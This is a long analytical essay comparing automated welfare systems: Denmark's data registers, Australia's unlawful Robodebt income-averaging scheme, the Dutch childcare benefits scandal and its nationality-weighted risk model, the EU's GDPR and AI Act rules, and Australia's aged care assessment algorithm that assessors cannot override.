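Other countries could copy the online forms more easily than the records behind them. Denmark has a population register, an income register and, for most residents, a bank account registered for payments from the state. Small error rates in such records add up. If a benefit depends on three registers that are each correct for 98 percent of people, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be correct for 94 percent. If each is correct for only 90 percent, the figure falls to 73 percent, and someone has to correct more than a quarter of cases.

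In Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Tilliden til den digitale offentlige sektor 2025* (2025), 84 percent of Danes also said that they generally trust these services. Trust may make people willing to let agencies share their data, but reliable services also create trust, so a government cannot assume that people will trust its services before they have proved reliable. People can also trust digital services without being enthusiastic about them. In the survey cited by Magtudredningen 2.0, the share of people who found digitalisation helpful fell from 58 to 42 percent in two years.

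In Denmark, 81 percent of people have at least basic digital skills, compared with 60 percent across the EU and 32 percent in Romania (Prajapati, 2026, *The EU is digital by default, but human by right*). A compulsory system like Denmark's would therefore exclude far more people in Romania unless it came with much more help.

Prajapati wants a legal right across the EU to deal with a human being and sees the Danish exemption as a model. People currently have to ask for that exemption. About 3 percent of people over 15 have no active MitID, and the Danish state knows who they are. It could offer them a paper form or an appointment before they ask, just as Estonia offers new parents their benefits.

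## Robodebt in Australia: automated debt notices without a lawful basis

From 2015 to 2019 Australia searched its records for people who might owe the state money, whereas Denmark and Estonia search theirs for people the state ought to pay. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the Centrelink benefit offices, compared the earnings people had declared while on benefits with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. When the figures differed and the person did not explain why, software calculated a debt and the department began collecting it.

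The scheme became known as Robodebt. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The method had no basis in law, and the government eventually had to repay or cancel A$1.751 billion. Much of the evidence about how this happened comes from a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, which heard 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) contains the commission's own overview of the scheme.

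### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that someone who has no work in a given fortnight gets help then. The tax office had only a total from each employer, for a period of up to a full financial year. DHS's software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period, a method called income averaging.

A hypothetical casual worker earns $13,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and then has no work. She claims benefits from January to June and correctly declares no earnings. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which the software divides by 26 to get $500 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she was on benefits. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

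| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,000 | $0 |
| On benefits | No | Yes |
| Earnings after averaging | $500 | $500 |
| Supposed overpayment | – | $200 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $2,600. DHS added a 10 percent penalty, which brings the debt to $2,860, although she owes nothing. A false debt like this is an exclusion error made years after the payment, because it takes back money she was eligible for.

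If her employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the software would have spread the $13,000 over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But correct dates would not help someone whose hours changed from week to week. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He had warned about the flaw in 2017, when he thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

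Some of the people DHS pursued had been overpaid. Irregular wages are hard to declare correctly, especially when an employer's pay period doesn't match Centrelink's fortnight. But DHS could not use averaging to distinguish these people from casual workers who had been paid correctly.

### What officials used to check

DHS had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to review the file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The officer read the file and contacted the person. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more exact pay records before DHS decided whether to raise a debt. In the casual worker's case, the employer's records would have shown that her wages stopped in December.

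Under the old process, officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, often when the person agreed that the result matched their earnings. Colleen Taylor, then a compliance officer in Queensland, recalls in the podcast *The woman who exposed Robodebt* that she and her colleagues avoided averaging as much as possible. In 2015 a manager told them that they would now average the tax data routinely.

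The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The old review process handled 20,000 files a year and would have taken 43 years to check them all. DHS therefore dropped the inquiries and treated the employer's annual total as the main evidence, even if neither the employer nor the person had confirmed how much of it was earned in any particular fortnight. The government expected the budget package containing the plan to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The Royal Commission found that keeping officials out of most cases was critical to those savings.

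The forecast was doubtful because a discrepancy does not always mean an overpayment. Officers had also already reviewed the biggest discrepancies from those years, so they had probably found most of the overpaid money.

### How the burden of proof moved to citizens

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by requiring people to find evidence that they did not owe money, whereas DHS previously had to find evidence that they did. This mattered even more because the events were up to five years old.

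The first letter listed the earnings that a person's employer had reported and directed the person to a website. It used phrases such as "You need to tell us" but cited no legal power to demand an answer. The staff who designed the letters had taken advice on "behavioural insights" and deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number, so that people would have to respond online. DHS told its officers to send anyone who still reached them by phone back to the website.

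Many people never replied to DHS, which wrote to former claimants at the addresses it still had or through an online government account they might no longer check. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. When someone did not reply, the software averaged their income and raised the debt. The 10 percent penalty followed automatically, as if not replying proved that the person had failed to report earnings.

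Replying could be just as risky. The website showed the employer's name, the total and the dates for the person to confirm. The casual worker might well have confirmed them, since she had earned $13,000 that year. The screen did not warn her that the software would then spread the money across the months when she had no work. DHS had not tested these screens with users before the launch and planned to do so in 2017.

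People needed payslips or bank records to dispute the figures, but DHS's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed or would not help, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The system also sometimes deleted income that a person had already declared, and it counted the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name. At times it stopped working.

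In September 2016 the Department of Human Services expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients had little basis for disputing it. In Indiana, by contrast, the highest court had ruled in 2012 that a state cannot take away benefits without telling people why.

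DHS collected the debts by deducting money from current benefits, seizing tax refunds and passing cases to debt collectors. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick took their own lives after receiving Robodebt notices, and their mothers later took part in the legal proceedings. The Royal Commission devoted a chapter to such deaths and found, as quoted in the Canberra Times, that individual deaths may have led to internal reviews, but never to a wider review of whether the debts were accurate or lawful. The commission also heard from people who felt like criminals and others who spent weeks proving they owed nothing. It concluded that some people "undoubtedly" paid money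 they did not owe because they could not prove otherwise. The number is unknown because DHS had stopped collecting the evidence that would have shown who owed what.

### What the lawyers knew

The Department of Social Services (DSS), which handled benefits policy, asked its own lawyers about the income-averaging plan in late 2014. They replied that the law based benefits on actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the legal changes.

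Cabinet's budget committee approved the scheme five weeks later without such legislation. The officials who drafted the proposal did not mention averaging and wrote, falsely, that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A new law would have had to change the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them, and the Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition in Parliament.

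The next chance to stop the scheme came in January 2017, when newspapers and social media were full of reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began to examine whether the scheme was legal. DSS obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who considered averaging acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or court ruling. Senior DSS officials gave the Ombudsman this opinion and withheld the one from 2014.

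When the Ombudsman asked for the earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax data. The plan had always allowed this. In April 2017 the Ombudsman wrongly reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers quoted the report to journalists, academics and a critical Senate committee, which made the scheme harder to challenge than if the Ombudsman had never investigated it.

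Some people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won because the member ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. DHS disagreed with these rulings, and under its agreement with DSS it should have referred them for a possible appeal to the tribunal's higher level. An appeal would have given the government a clearer ruling on a question that affected hundreds of thousands of people. Instead, DHS gathered better evidence in the individual case and continued to use averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people who appealed later could not easily learn that others had won.

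In August 2018 a private law firm, Clayton Utz, sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the law did not permit averaging tax data to calculate debts. Nobody asked the firm to finalise the advice. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, government lawyers advised the Department of Human Services (DHS) that averaging could not prove it. DHS recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, rather than defend the method in court. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who confirmed in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence.

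A second case, brought by a woman named Amato, ended in November 2019 with a court declaration to the same effect. Carney explains that the debts failed because DHS had no real evidence for them and had wrongly left citizens to disprove them. The minister announced on 19 November that DHS would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

### Front-line staff who objected

Compliance officers saw the flaw in income averaging before the courts did, because they had spent years comparing tax totals with payslips. One of them, Taylor, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 about the debts that averaging would create, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Canberra Times reports that she warned that the government was "stealing" from the most vulnerable, and that she retired in mid-2017 after nobody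 acted.

Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, says she told her team leader in mid-2016 that it was wrong to average the pay of people whose casual earnings changed every fortnight. She says the reply was that she could carry on with the work, ask for a transfer, or find a job outside the public service (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). Blake is suing the government in the Federal Court and alleges that her managers treated her worse after she testified to the Royal Commission in January 2023.

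*More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) summarises anonymous submissions to the Royal Commission in which other staff wrote that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. They wrote these accounts long after the government had conceded the point, so hindsight may have influenced them. Taylor's messages are better evidence because she sent them months before the full online launch.

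As Schmitz and Bryson would expect, a few officials at DHS objected. But they could only take their objections to managers who had savings to deliver, and the software kept raising debts regardless. Under the old process, an officer who distrusted averaging could at least have kept it out of her own files.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult front-line staff while designing new programmes, that managers be required to review and respond to staff feedback, and that senior executives spend some time serving the public. It also recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions. Publication may be the more durable reform, because a lawyer outside the government can use a published ruling even if the agency ignores it.

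### Which officials faced consequences

The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. It paid claimants about $112 million in compensation, on top of refunds of $746 million to some 381,000 people. Because of the settlement, no judge heard evidence at a trial about who had known what.

The Royal Commission supplied much of that evidence, and it referred several people to other bodies in a sealed chapter of its report. The Australian Public Service Commission then found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Kathryn Campbell, the former head of DHS, committed 12 of these breaches, including failing to make sure anyone sought legal advice. The Australian Public Service Commission also said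 that almost all of the officials had failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged.

Six people, including Morrison and Campbell, went before the National Anti-Corruption Commission. It opened its investigation in April 2025, 21 months after the referral, and examined all six. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found in March 2026 that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

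- Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.
- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. She had herself emailed colleagues with concerns about the "smoothing process" before Cabinet approved it.

Neither faces prosecution. The anti-corruption commission decides on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The law also bars prosecutors from using key admissions that witnesses made when they were compelled to answer questions during the investigation, although those answers helped to establish the facts.

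The commission cleared the other four of corruption. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, its view of Morrison differed from that of the Royal Commission, which had referred him for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result and said it supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. Officials had averaged incomes before 2015, but sparingly and alongside other checks, so the earlier practice does little to justify using it automatically on hundreds of thousands of people.

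### The second settlement

The first settlement came before the Royal Commission uncovered new information, including attempts by officials to mislead investigators. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that the claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, used this information to seek further compensation. Justice Jonathan Beach approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026 and criticised officials who had been "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

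The settlement is worth $548.5 million, with $475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people will share the compensation, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). They will receive an average of $3,800 each and make up fewer than a quarter of the 526,000 people against whom DHS had raised debts. Some of the others may not have been eligible, but those who were had to respond to a notice and register by May 2026. People who had moved house or stopped checking their government account could miss this notice, as they had the original letters.

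Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. On 21 October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* still gave expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 onwards for individual assessments. Someone who wants compensation for their particular losses from a 2016 debt may therefore wait 12 years.

Parliament passed a bill in September to protect Robodebt compensation payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Under the government's plan, described in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the compensation will not count as income for people on benefits. Otherwise, Centrelink might have cut their benefits. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that Omni Bridgeway, which funded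 the class action, is appealing against a decision that halved its $71 million commission.

### Whether automation was to blame

Scholars disagree about how far technology caused the disaster. Carney cites Paul Henman, who argues that Robodebt was not a technological failure and blames a public service too eager to please ministers. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney, who wants a law to govern automated decisions, similarly blames "a culture of compliance" and ministers and departments that put budget outcomes first.

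Removing the software would not have made Robodebt lawful. In 2015, before the online system existed, the Department of Human Services (DHS) ran a version of the scheme by hand. When people did not respond, officials raised debts from the same tax data, without the inquiries that the old process had required. DHS had for years matched tax and benefit records by computer without the same result, because officers investigated each case before raising a debt. It was also people who kept the legal advice from Cabinet and the Ombudsman.

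The political climate also mattered, because a government that expects to find welfare cheats will more readily accept a system that treats people who don't respond as guilty. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", although the Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule.

Automation made the damage much larger. Within months of launching the online system, DHS had raised debts based on averaged income against almost 100,000 people, about as many as the files its officers used to review in five years. Some of that speed came from dropping the inquiries, which DHS could have done without new software. But the promised savings depended on handling most cases without staff, and Cabinet would probably have found the plan much less attractive if it had needed thousands of officials.

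Automation also prevented staff from stopping mistakes. A Senate committee report, excerpted by barnoldlaw (2022), describes a woman with a brain injury whose debt the tribunal was reviewing. The agency confirmed that her record showed recovery should pause, but a welfare rights service told the committee that staff could not override the automated process. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group, told the committee that a data match should only be the starting point for an investigation by an official.

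Blaming managers instead of automation is therefore misleading, because managers chose to remove the phone number, the call to the employer and the override, and the software let them do this in hundreds of thousands of cases at once. Legal authority would not have made the debts accurate either. If Parliament had passed the legislation DSS thought necessary, the casual worker would still have received a demand for $2,860 she did not owe, and would have had less chance of defeating it in court.

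The scheme saved little work because the website failed so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* puts the cost to the government at $565.2 million, compared with the $1.7 billion it had hoped to gain. The second settlement will roughly double that cost. News reports often give a figure of $2.4 billion, which is higher mainly because it includes unlawful debts that the government refunded or cancelled.

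## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: risk scores and officials who applied harsh rules

Robodebt removed officials from most cases, but officials at the Dutch tax authority still read parents' files, asked for documents and decided who was a fraudster. A risk score helped to choose whom they examined. Judges upheld many of the results. Despite these checks, tens of thousands of families had to repay money they should have kept. The case is therefore a test of the common assurance that a person will check an automated system's output.

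### A benefit paid in advance

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. It covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to 96 percent for people on low incomes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that parents receive the money in advance. The authorities calculate the final amount afterwards and reclaim any overpayment.

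Parents pay the rest of the bill themselves. Until 2019, the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid this share in full were entitled to no benefit for that year. Parents could also lose the whole benefit because of a missing signature on the childcare contract.

Suppose a cleaner and a well-paid manager each have a childcare bill of €15,000 a year, and each pays €100 too little.

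| | Cleaner | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Share covered by the state | 96% | One third |
| Benefit received in advance | €14,400 | €5,000 |
| Own contribution due | €600 | €10,000 |
| Own contribution paid | €500 | €9,900 |
| Repayment if the benefit follows the costs actually paid | €96 | €33 |
| Repayment under the strict reading | €14,400 | €5,000 |

Under the strict reading, the cleaner's repayment is 150 times larger, and she owes almost three times as much as the manager for the same mistake. If an official had also labelled her a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" was added automatically. Nobody verified it, and she lost the right to pay in instalments. Amnesty describes families who fell into debt, lost their homes or broke up under the strain.

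### What the risk model scored

In 2013 the tax authority began using a statistical model, the risk classification model, to score applications for risk. The model gave each new application points for several dozen factors, based on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It was also "self-learning", meaning it could adjust itself as new data came in.

The tax authority automatically approved applications with low risk scores. It sent those with the highest scores to an official for manual review and immediately suspended the parents' payments, before the official had found anything wrong. The official could then ask for evidence and label the application fraudulent, but was not told why the score was high.

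One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and parents without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept because the answer changed the score. An agency may need a parent's nationality or residence status to decide whether they qualify, but that is a different purpose from predicting whether their claim is false.

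A model trained on old files can also reproduce officials' earlier suspicions in its risk scores. In an invented example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents each submit one application, and 10 percent of the applications in each group contain a mistake. Officials check 100 of the Dutch parents and find 10 mistakes, then check 400 of the foreign parents and find 40. If the records count every unchecked application as correct, foreign parents appear to make four times as many mistakes. A model trained on those records would send more foreign parents for review, and those reviews would add more foreign parents' mistakes to the records. Whether the Dutch model went wrong in this way depends on how officials had chosen the files used to train it.

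The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be selected for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

Removing the citizenship question would not necessarily close such a gap, because other factors can act as proxies for citizenship. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes discriminatory fraud detection by the Dutch student finance office, the successor of the grants office that Bovens and Zouridis studied. Its risk profile used age, type of education and the distance between a student's address and the parents' home, but not nationality. Students with a migration background still came under suspicion more often.

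### Searches, group investigations and a blacklist

Amnesty calls the risk model a "small but important" part of the scandal. Officials also found suspects in ways that needed little more than a database and a spreadsheet.

| Method | How it selected parents | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | Points for several dozen factors, including citizenship | Suspended payments and review by an official |
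| Nationality searches | Officials suspected some people and looked up others of the same nationality | Investigation of the whole group |
| Group investigations | A fraud team suspected a childcare provider or childminding agency | Officials stopped or checked the benefits of its clients together |
| Blacklist | Staff recorded suspicions, often without checking them | Other staff saw the entry and could treat the person more strictly |

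In one nationality search, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian citizens led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Even if every suspicion had been right, about 98 percent of the people investigated would have had no connection to the alert beyond their nationality. Officials also picked out families with Caribbean roots by hand and referred to them as an "Antillean nest".

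The best-known group investigation concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Officials stopped benefits for its clients because they suspected the agency, and the parents then had to prove their innocence. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families. The blacklist used across the tax authority, known by its Dutch initials FSV, covered about 270,000 people, most of whom did not know they were on it.

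Prejudice therefore entered through both the risk model, which applied it to every application, and officials, who applied it in the cases they chose to examine. The strict repayment rule did the greatest damage to parents, however they came under suspicion.

### Why human review did not protect parents

The software automatically approved parents with low risk scores and sent those with high scores to officials for review. The parents approved automatically were often better off than those who received human review, which is supposed to be a safeguard.

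Part of the problem was that officials saw a high risk score without the reasons for it, so they could not tell whether it reflected a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport. An official who knows only that the computer has flagged a file may look for something to justify the flag, which is a form of automation bias. The share of high-scoring files that officials cleared would show how far they questioned the model.

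Officials also had a reason to find against parents. The tax authority had to show that it reclaimed enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, and correctly leaving a family alone brought in nothing. When parents asked which document was missing or what they had done wrong, officials often did not tell them, and Indiana's letters to claimants were similarly unclear.

Better information and different targets would have protected parents who had made no mistake. They would have helped the cleaner much less, because checking the facts cannot correct a rule that imposes a ruinous penalty even when the facts are right. Her official could study the file carefully, confirm that she was €100 short, believe that she had acted in good faith, and still demand €14,400.

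For years, officials could point to rulings by the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law when parents appealed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the tax authority could set a proportionate repayment. Parliament had not changed the statute in the meantime. The existing law had already allowed the discretion that would have protected families, but the agency and the court had both denied this.

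The scandal weakens the argument that front-line officials are a safeguard because they can make exceptions. They can do so only if they believe they are allowed to, and if their managers and the courts will support them. Human review can still be useful. The Council of State's change of mind was itself a human judgment, and an official who could see the reasons for a score and reduce a disproportionate demand would have had a real chance of preventing harm.

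### The warning and the resignation

At least one official saw the injustice early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the benefits department, wrote in an internal memo that the tax authority had acted reprehensibly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for redress.

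Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry in July 2020. Its report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020), blamed several institutions rather than a single person or system. Nextens, a tax publisher, summarised the report as finding that the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority had all failed. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, the committee's chair, van Dam (2020), said that ministers and senior officials had had several chances since 2005 to prevent, reduce or repair the harm.

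Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election that was already due. Rutte's party won the election, and he remained prime minister. Prosecutors had decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

In December 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data in childcare benefits, including in the risk model. In April 2022 it imposed a second fine of €3.7 million for the blacklist. The fines officially established that the tax authority had broken the law, but because one part of the state was paying another, they probably did little to deter individual managers.

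### Redress by caseworker

The government promised every victim at least €30,000. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). It had awarded these victims an average of about €40,400 each.

The programme had cost about €6.9 billion by then, out of a budget of €11.3 billion, according to the government's answers to MPs in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Only about €1.7 billion of that was basic compensation. The state also pays off victims' debts, funds help from municipalities, runs schemes for children and former partners, and employs staff to judge the claims.

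Each applicant gets a personal caseworker, who listens to the parent's account, explains what happened in each year and apologises on the state's behalf if the parent was a victim. Parents rate this contact well, but a quick first check missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all those recognised.

There may be even more mistakes in the other direction. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received victim status. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry did not directly deny the figure but said nobody could establish it without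 reassessing every file. If NRC is right, almost half of the recognised victims were not victims, so the official total is a poor measure of how many families the tax authority harmed. The government does not plan to reclaim the compensation.

Redress is also slow. By the end of 2025 judges had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The government wants to finish financial redress by the end of 2027 but expects to miss that date, and Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026)).

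Parents who suffered further losses, such as damage to their health, can claim for them by listing them on a government website or by telling their story to a foundation called SGH. Parents who use the website may get an offer within a month, while SGH takes about three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions. Both routes use the same principles, yet four in five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some may expect more money from SGH, while others may want a person to hear them or may not trust another government form. SGH settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the target.

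The state's liability may still grow. In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one victim, because it could have foreseen that years of debt collection would harm them (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). MPs have since asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The authorities also took children from some affected families into care, and *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025) describes lasting damage to the bond between those children and their parents.

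### What European law now requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Dutch law authorises automated decisions for public tasks unless they are based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone.

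Although the word "solely" in Article 22 seems to exclude a system with officials in it, European regulators have advised that a token check does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to accept or refuse a customer. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably cover the suspension of a parent's payments because of a high score, even if an official reviewed the file later.

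The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act exempts some systems that perform only preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. This limit matters for models like the Dutch one, which a developer might argue only selects files for checking.

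Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Before using such a system, a public agency must assess the risks to fundamental rights. It must assign oversight to trained staff who understand the system's limits, know about automation bias and can override the output. It must also tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them, and they can ask for an explanation of its role.

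These duties do not yet apply to benefits. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, proposed by the European Commission in November 2025, that postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly first. The Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring has applied since February 2025.

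The AI Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's income averaging. Article 22 applies to any automated processing, however simple.

Neither law sets how much a parent should repay for a €100 mistake. The Dutch parliament changed the country's repayment rules in 2020, making repayment proportionate and adding a hardship clause of the kind Bovens and Zouridis had proposed 18 years earlier. The tax authority can still reduce a benefit to zero. It did so in 4,500 cases for 2020 because it could not establish whether the family had used any childcare, according to a government letter published by 1848.nl. Some of those parents may have used none, and others may have used it but not sent proof.

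Dutch benefits are also still paid as advances (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2025). More than six million households receive about €22 billion a year before they know how much of it they can keep.

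## Care assessments in Australia that staff cannot override

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm in Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool has set how much government-funded care an older person gets at home. The assessors who enter the answers must accept the result. They know they have almost no freedom to change it, whereas Dutch tax officials had more freedom to spare parents than they or the courts believed. Unlike Robodebt, the tool is authorised by legislation, which raises the question of whether a lawful formula that treats everyone alike still needs an official who can overrule it.

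### From an interview to a budget

Suppose an assessor visits a widow of 84 who has trouble washing and has begun to forget her pills. The assessor asks about her health, mobility and circumstances and enters the answers in the tool. If her answers warrant it, the assessor adds one or more of 11 standard clinical tests, such as those for memory, depression or incontinence. The assessor and the widow also write a support plan together, covering her concerns, goals and the services that might help.

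The algorithm then works through three layers, according to internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026):

1. What she can do for herself.
2. How well her present help, such as a daughter who visits, already meets her needs.
3. "Compounding factors" that make her case more complex than those of other people with similar abilities and help.

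The result is a refusal of ongoing support, a place in a basic home support programme, or one of eight levels of a larger programme called Support at Home. A separate algorithm sets the applicant's priority, which affects how long they wait. Trilogy Care's *Support at Home classifications 1-8*, a care provider's guide, lists annual budgets from November 2025 of $10,731 at level 1 to $78,106 at level 8. Someone placed at level 3 ($21,966) who should have been at level 4 ($29,696) would lose $7,730 of care a year.

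HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reports that the department stresses the tool is rule-based and not AI. But the third layer uses statistical formulas called regression equations. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that these formulas draw on experts' scores of how much support people would need, given their assessment answers. The algorithm therefore relies on the same kind of professional judgment that assessors can no longer use to correct it.

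### How assessors lost the power to change the result

In May 2025 the official guide still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results. A new manual, released the day before Support at Home began, limited overrides to short-term help, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. Assessors could no longer move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The department made no exception for First Nations people. It planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers.

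A Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the power was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If so, the guide stated that assessors would have an override about a year after the government had decided against it. A second official, the assessment delegate, issues the formal approval but has no more power over the level than the assessor. The department's *Statement on automated administrative actions* (2025) describes these classification decisions simply as automated.

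The department tried out the assessment questions on 22,002 people in 2023 and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to check the data. Taylor Fry advised that it was prudent to run such a system for a time before letting it determine funding. It said its opinion took into account the possibility that a person would still make the final decision, and that it had not examined whether the system could work without one. It also found that assessors had rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, so there was less data on problems like the widow's forgotten pills.

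### The reasons for a fixed formula

The department's main reason is that two people with similar needs should get the same budget, whichever assessor visits and wherever they live. The government pays many organisations to carry out assessments across the country, and some might be more generous than others. A formula can prevent decisions like that of the Dutch grants officials who gave a student less because she could sew.

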